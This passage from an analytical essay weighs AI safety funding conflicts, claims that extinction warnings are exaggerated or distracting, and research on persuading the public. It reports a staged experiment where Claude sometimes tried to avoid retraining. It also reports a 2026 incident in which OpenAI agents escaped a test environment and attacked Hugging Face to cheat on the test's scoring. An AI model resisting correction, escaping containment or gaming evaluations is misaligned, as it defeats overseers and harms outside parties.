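SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better criticism that doesn't depend on a conspiracy. METR has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it.

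The Foundation for Freedom Online objects to METR partly because its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has argued for open borders. Her views on immigration do not affect whether a model can break into a computer network.

Hiring a commercial firm creates a different conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture presumably has fewer personal ties to Anthropic than METR does, but it could lose its fee if it displeases Anthropic.

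A second evaluation may not help much if it comes from the same circle as the first. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Guidelight's chief executive is Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies in 2017, and he has also worked for a charity that directs money to AI safety.

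### The money against regulation

The industry's best-known political group is Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

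By then the group had gone the previous quarter without a donation, Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway regretted giving at all. Hashim and Irwin are not neutral, since they write for Transformer, but super PACs must disclose their donations and spending to the government.

Meta has also backed super PACs, and Sacks has started one. The New York Post article on safety donors quotes Nathan Leamer accusing a "huge ecosystem" of spreading fear. Leamer runs Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. A reader who saw only his quotation would not know that AI investors fund his side too.

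Anthropic spends money on elections too. In November 2025, Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* relayed a report that a new group favouring AI safety would probably draw on Anthropic's executives and staff but not on the company itself. In February 2026, the company gave the group, Public First (unrelated to the polling firm of the same name), $20 million. In October, Hashim and Irwin report, Anthropic gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener has long supported AI safety laws, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the politicians it helps elect will regulate it.

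In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups opposing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

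A company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying its other critics. But messages to legislators about an AI safety bill had little to do with that question, and a small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer a demand for them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 each side accused the other of staging public opinion. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X at 8:04 pm Eastern time on 8 September, 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published its story about him. The thread drew more than 123 million views within a day.

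Amuse on X makes the case that this was arranged. Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network shared the thread within 15 minutes, and Tallinn's fund supports two of their three organisations. Another early sharer worked at Coefficient Giving. In 2022, Coxon had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence five days before the resignation, and he cited Coxon in support of it the morning after the thread appeared. Sacks went further, suggesting that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Coxon said that he had worked with no one, and Amuse on X concedes that the scholarship is consistent with both accounts.

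The Journal's head start shows that somebody, possibly Coxon himself, briefed a reporter in advance, as people with a story to tell often do. The quick responses show that advocates follow one another closely, and they may well have known what was coming. Neither fact shows that Anthropic or a donor planned the resignation.

Muse's stronger point is that much of the press treated Coxon's forecast as a disclosure. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet."

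The backlash was almost immediate. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused Coxon of laundering "doomer narratives" on television. President Trump made his "hoax" remark, and around the same time the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) described using keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had appeared before Coxon resigned, and all rose sharply afterwards.

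Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives. These included the accounts of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, two other groups that oppose regulation, and the All-In podcast, on which Sacks appears. But people with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". So did a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think the fears are industry hype.

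This is useful evidence about who was loudest but weaker evidence of coordination, because dozens of people who dislike AI regulation would post after such a big story even if they had never spoken to each other. Muse's argument about the people who shared Coxon's thread has the same flaw. Johnston chose the accounts because they attacked AI safety, so his sample can't show what share of all sceptics have industry ties. He also didn't analyse the safety side the same way, though he accepts that it too has many well-funded groups.

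Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. He had published a similar piece in January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, about more than a dozen conservative influencers who posted suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The similarities suggest that somebody supplied the wording, but not that anybody paid the influencers.

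### What funding can show

Knowing who pays for an organisation helps a reader guess what it will avoid saying. A group that Andreessen Horowitz funds is unlikely to conclude that AI start-ups need strict rules. An evaluator that depends on Anthropic for access may hesitate to call for the company to be shut down. The reader can then look for those conclusions from people with different donors.

Grant records are weaker evidence of whether money changed anyone's mind, because donors usually pick people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, five years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt has collected old forum posts to argue that leading effective altruists cared most about AI from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. In one of these posts, from 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that people like him should be "kind of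 quiet" about AI risk in public. If she is right, recruits had good reason to feel misled, but her evidence also makes it harder to believe that the leaders took up the cause for money.

Who funds a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Industry money doesn't refute Sacks either. If METR reports that a model can break into a network, another evaluator with the same access can repeat the test, so METR's donors matter very little. Nobody can check a forecast like Coxon's this way, so listeners have to rely more on his judgement. It is therefore fair to ask who has supported both him and those who call the danger a hoax. The answers might explain how they came to their opinions, but listeners would still need evidence about how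 well AI companies can control their systems.

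## Are the warnings exaggerated, and do they distract from present harms?

Some warnings about AI are exaggerated, and nobody can reliably calculate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But hundreds of published researchers think the chance is too high to ignore, and in 2026 AI agents did some of what the warnings had described. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about the harm AI is already doing. There is less evidence about whether the warnings distract legislators and donors.

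### What fearmongering is

Fearmongering means stating a danger more strongly than the evidence allows, in order to frighten people. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is probably cancer will scare him, but she isn't fearmongering if the scan supports her. Someone who overstates a danger because he has misread the evidence is wrong, but he isn't fearmongering either.

People often use "fearmongering" more loosely. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. But a warning can be unconstructive without going beyond the evidence.

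Some advocates do exaggerate. In December 2024 researchers described an experiment in which they told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it sometimes tried to avoid the retraining. An X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posted that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". The account didn't mention that researchers had set up the situation, and one of them tried to correct the impression this gave.

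Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade is frightening. But he called it his personal view and later said that the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. If his claim is exaggerated, it is because the estimate is too high.

### Where the percentages come from

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI rest only on personal judgement, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses burn down every year, and an engineer can work out when a bridge will fail from the strength of its steel. But AI has never caused an extinction, and researchers have no accepted theory of when it would. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026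 that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Sensible people can reach very different estimates of extinction risk from the same argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the usual case for extinction as a chain of three steps, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and has aims that are lethal to humans. Suppose one reader thinks each step is 80% likely if the previous one happens, and another thinks each is 20% likely. The first should put the chance of extinction at about 51% and the second at 0.8%, and no experiment so far could establish which estimate is closer.

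The published figures often measure different things, too. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. He gave the same figure in an interview without setting a time limit, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors said 60–80%, some respondents called the evidence very weak, and others said nobody knew enough to give a number (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

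Even the format of a question can change the answer enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given the odds of some other events as examples. People whose answers change that much probably had no firm estimate.

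Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that people must be able to "prove or disprove" a scientific claim. She made the point in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether a model deceives its users or breaks into computers, but they can't safely test the last step, whether it would cause a catastrophe.

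An extinction percentage is therefore best read as a statement of how worried someone is, and anyone who presents it as a measurement is exaggerating. People who say the risk is practically zero don't have a method for measuring it either.

### Crying wolf

Critics also say that AI companies and campaigners have raised the alarm before and been wrong. Their usual first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks weak by today's standards, and people now joke about the headlines that called it "too dangerous to release".

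A later example is the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody paused, stronger models came out, and no civilisational catastrophe followed. The same year The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended that developers stop work on certain models, or withdraw them, if they couldn't prove them "absolutely trustworthy". The threshold was low enough to include Meta's Llama 2, which is now best known for refusing harmless questions and which anyone could already download.

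These criticisms of the advocates' judgement are fair, but none of them shows that a prediction of extinction has failed. OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda, and said at the time that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. The 2023 letter gave no date for a disaster. Hinton predicted that year that AI would overtake humans in five to 20 years. His prediction can't be shown wrong until 2043, so it can't yet be called a false alarm, though a sceptic may reasonably find a 20-year window too convenient.

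A precaution against an uncertain danger can be justified even if the danger never arrives. A family that insures its house for 30 years without a fire hasn't wasted its money. Sometimes the precaution is the reason nothing happened. Programmers spent years fixing old software before 1 January 2000, and when few systems failed, many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a hoax. But countries that spent much less also had few problems, so some of the effort was probably unnecessary.

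Years without a disaster should still count against a forecaster who warned of one, and how much depends on the probability she gave. If she gave disaster a 10% chance each year, her forecast implies a 59% chance of five quiet years in a row, so such a run is weak evidence against her. If she gave it a 50% chance each year, her forecast implies only a 3% chance of such a run, and her listeners should stop trusting her if it happens. People who say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon are risking their credibility in a way that people who say "10%" are not.

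The record on the speed of AI progress is more favourable to the people accused of hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd was assessing his own forecasts as well as other people's and had an earlier article to defend, though he concluded that he had also been too cautious. Fast progress makes it harder to dismiss warnings as sales talk, but it doesn't show that AI will be lethal.

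### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that the warnings are exaggerated. They accept that AI will transform the economy, but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor first distinguish between inventing a capable model and using it for important work. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and find out who is liable for mistakes before using a new model. They then argue that the danger comes more from the power people give an AI than from its intelligence. A company is unlikely to let an AI run a power station before the AI has proved reliable at smaller jobs, and a company that tries will probably lose money.

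Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control an AI without making sure its aims are good. A bank limits what each clerk can do, keeps records and requires a second signature on large payments, so that it doesn't rely on its clerks' honesty alone. Engineers can restrict and monitor AI systems in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather strengthen society's defences against hacking and disease than restrict who may build advanced models, which they fear would concentrate power in a few hands. They regard extinction by a misaligned AI as speculative, but they take accidents, misuse and growing inequality seriously.

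This argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligent program would automatically rule the world. But it depends on companies using the ordinary controls well, and competition can push them not to. A hospital's caution about adopting AI also wouldn't help if an AI can do serious damage from inside the laboratory that is testing it.

### What AI researchers think

The broadest recent evidence on expert opinion is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked respondents how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

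Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question, one limited to the next hundred years. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The researchers' estimates varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". They also disagreed about policy, with 34% saying a faster pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic and 34% saying a slower one would.

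The survey has several weaknesses:

- Response rate. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. It removed those it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been keener to reply, an objection that a reader raised to the 2023 edition in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024).
- Wording. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also complained that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea.
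- Expertise. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The same researchers gave 2042 as the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation. It is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the first objection for the 2023 edition. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was 5% both for all respondents and for those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

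A different survey seems to contradict this one. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". Her team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about AI, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts says that survey had a response rate of 4%. But both results can be right, because a person may think there is a 10% chance that their house will flood in their lifetime and still say that their job worries them most.

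The AI Impacts survey doesn't show what share of all researchers are worried, because nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. But about 760 published researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, which is enough to refute the claim that only company executives and cranks believe in the danger. It isn't enough to establish that the chance is 10%, and similar answers from chatbots don't help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same question, but those models learned from what people had written.

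### The escaped agents of 2026

For years, most evidence that AI systems would evade human control came from staged experiments, and sceptics could reply that researchers had set the systems up to misbehave. That objection became harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The people running the test didn't know the attack was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

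The incidents support a central part of the warnings, that capable systems can pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend or notice. This time there was a victim outside the company, so the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

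The attacks are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, and they attacked mainly to find out how it was scored and to cheat. Nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. Killing everyone would also require action in the physical world. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making a deadly virus and releasing it. That is possible, but it assumes that superintelligence will arrive, which is disputed. Making the virus would also be hard. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said in the same article that success depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that an attempt would more likely fail.

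Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can call the attack an ordinary security failure that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented. They may be right, but a leading AI company didn't have those controls. The incidents should make people less confident that companies will take ordinary precautions, and somewhat more worried about the early links in the chain, though the last link remains about as uncertain as before.

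### The charge of distraction

AI ethics scholars have a different complaint. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that people should focus on the real harm AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography, instead of "end-of-humanity hype". In their view, stories about rogue machines take attention away from the victims and from the companies responsible. If software rejects a job applicant because of her race, people chose to sell and buy that software, but a story about AI escaping human control puts the blame on the machine.

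Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, arguing that many of the people trying to build superintelligence and many of those who fear it share a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. That history might explain why some donors care more about distant generations than about today's workers, but it has no bearing on whether an AI can escape. Gebru and Torres also recommended building systems for well-defined purposes, which engineers can test properly, and someone who fears extinction could support that too.

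Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best afterwards.

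Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

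The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. This fits *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, which argues that one worry about AI tends to add to another. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

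In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for a reliable finding, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. The result is probably a fluke, but it leaves some doubt about whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms.

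The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Participants could also rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose which to discuss.

### Legislators and donors

Kayser-Bril offers some evidence that the warnings distracted politicians. He points out that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

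The order of events fits his theory, but she may have wanted lighter rules to help European companies. The Act that passed in 2024 still dealt largely with present harms, including biased hiring software. Other governments also kept present harms in view. President Biden's order on AI of October 2023 covered both dangerous models and discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from immediate problems. When Congress passed the Take It Down Act against fake intimate images in 2025, it still hadn't passed a law on the risk of human extinction from AI.

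The British AI institute's decision to stop working on bias and concentrate on the most serious risks is a better example of distraction, though fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for it. Ministers were also trying to please businesses and a new American administration that disliked such work.

It is harder to tell how much of the money for work on extreme risks would otherwise have gone to AI ethics, because donors might have paid for pandemic research or malaria nets instead. In November 2023, at the height of the publicity about extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its effects on workers and democracy. But well-paid fellowships in AI safety may have drawn some young researchers away from studying discrimination.

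*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about investment. Critics say that talk of extinction created hype, which brought in money and drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but they can do that without mentioning extinction, as Meta has shown.

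Nobody seems to have studied legislators and donors the way Hoes and Gilardi studied the public. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Researchers could start by counting the hearings, bills and grants on discrimination and surveillance before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. If those numbers fell while work on extreme risks grew, the ethics scholars would have a much stronger case.

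## Which warnings and which speakers do people believe?

Americans are more willing to act on warnings about lost jobs and harm to children than on warnings about extinction. They say they trust university researchers and international bodies most on AI safety. In one set of message tests, the story of the Hugging Face attack persuaded conservatives who had not found warnings from company heads convincing. Campaigners disagree about how far to adapt their campaigns to these findings, partly because a persuasive message can still mislead people.

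### Fear works better with a remedy

Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. A fear appeal tries to scare people about a danger so that they will do what it recommends, such as getting a vaccine. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, about 27,000 people in all. On average, people who saw a fear appeal ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than people who saw a milder message or none. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be closer to the recommendation than one from the second about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

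Fear appeals do better when they offer a remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages that said the recommended action would work or that people were able to do it. An earlier review, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), helps explain why. A smoker who thinks he can escape the danger by quitting may quit, but if he sees no way out, he may try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, so avoidance probably weakens a warning more often than it makes it backfire.

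Bigsby and Albarracín also did their own analysis, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when they said the recommended action was effective, but telling people they were capable of doing it made no difference. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a more sceptical review, disagrees. It argues against threatening health messages and puts more weight on people's confidence that they can act.

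If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, a campaigner gains little by saying that a petition takes only a minute to sign, and more by showing that petitions work. It is difficult to show that one person's action works when the risk is extinction. A smoker who reads that smoking causes cancer can protect herself by quitting, whatever anyone else does. If she reads that superintelligence could kill everyone, she can write to her representative, but she will be safe only if companies and governments in several countries also act.

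More fear probably doesn't help either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost no difference in effect between moderately and highly frightening messages (−0.05), though only 21 samples allowed the comparison. So an advocate who tells people that everyone they love may soon be dead may be no more persuasive than one who describes the danger calmly. Fear appeals also worked better for things people had to do only once, so they may be better at getting a signature than at keeping someone in a campaign for years.

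Researchers rarely check what people do after a warning. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok could analyse only six experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that counted vaccinations found no difference.

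### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who want public pressure for AI rules should stop leading with extinction. Their survey supports this more convincingly than their psychological explanation does.

The explanation has three parts:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, so they dismiss messages that say everyone may die.
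- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The first part relies on terror management theory, the theory that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions about when mentioning death strengthens or weakens a fear appeal, and the data supported none of them. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation well either, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both are about mass death. People in focus groups also repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves when they talked about the danger to children.

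The third part is more plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, which did influence public opinion. They point out that two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks and that millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about losing control of AI should become more believable once something similar has happened.

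For the survey, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

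This method ranks messages against each other, so the one that comes last could still persuade people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. A better-written warning about extinction might have ranked higher, though probably not above the messages about jobs.

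The British experiment mentioned earlier, by the research organisation Social Change Lab, also put extinction last. But job losses scored only 58 out of 100 there, while environmental harms scored 100. Differences between the countries may explain some of this. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in focus groups that people care a great deal about their jobs but see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom think of political action, so worry about jobs can be very common without leading to protest.

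Social Change Lab had set out to help campaigners. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The group planned to measure actions such as signing a petition, as well as what people said they would do. This is a better test than asking people to choose between messages.

### From company heads to Hugging Face

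The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

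The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

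The attack was more persuasive, probably because it had already happened and listeners didn't have to take an executive's word for it.

Still, the evidence is weak. Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part, and it gives no scores, so nobody can check how large the effect was. It also changed other parts of the script, which may explain some of the improvement. The first version said that AI makes people dumber, which was poorly received because users didn't think it had made them dumber. The second said that AI is dehumanising, which was received much better, and also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction.

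Participants were just as skeptical of optimistic forecasts. Engagious tested an opposing script with promises of great advances in health, food production and the economy, and many participants didn't believe it. They seem to have doubted big claims about the future in general, whether frightening or hopeful.

The scripts ended with remedies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She doubted that the remedy would work, the kind of doubt that matters most in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis.

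### Whom people trust

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, respondents trusted university researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, hosts the survey on its website. One in five respondents trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. People who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

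These are statements about trust, and people may say they trust a professor without being persuaded by one. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the speaker, such as an executive, a former employee, a professor, a general or a pastor. Some versions could add that one of the parties agrees. Engagious's tests can't isolate the effect of any one speaker, because the first script named three company heads together and the second replaced them with an event.

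Older health research gives some idea of how much the speaker might matter. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1975 experiment in which Fukada tried to persuade women to get tested for syphilis, varying both how credible the source was and how effective the message made the test seem. The table shows how much more the fear appeal influenced the women than the comparison message did, in standard deviations.

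| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Test seems less effective | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Test seems more effective | 0.31 | 0.89 |

In this study, a believable speaker made at least as much difference as a convincing remedy, and the message did best with both. But each figure is based on only 76 women. In a 2008 experiment by de Hoog and colleagues, with even fewer people, the less credible source did slightly better (0.41 against 0.25).

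Some people in AI safety think the field's own speakers contribute to public distrust. A survey described in Transformer asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, and a common answer was that the community was too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect something had gone wrong.

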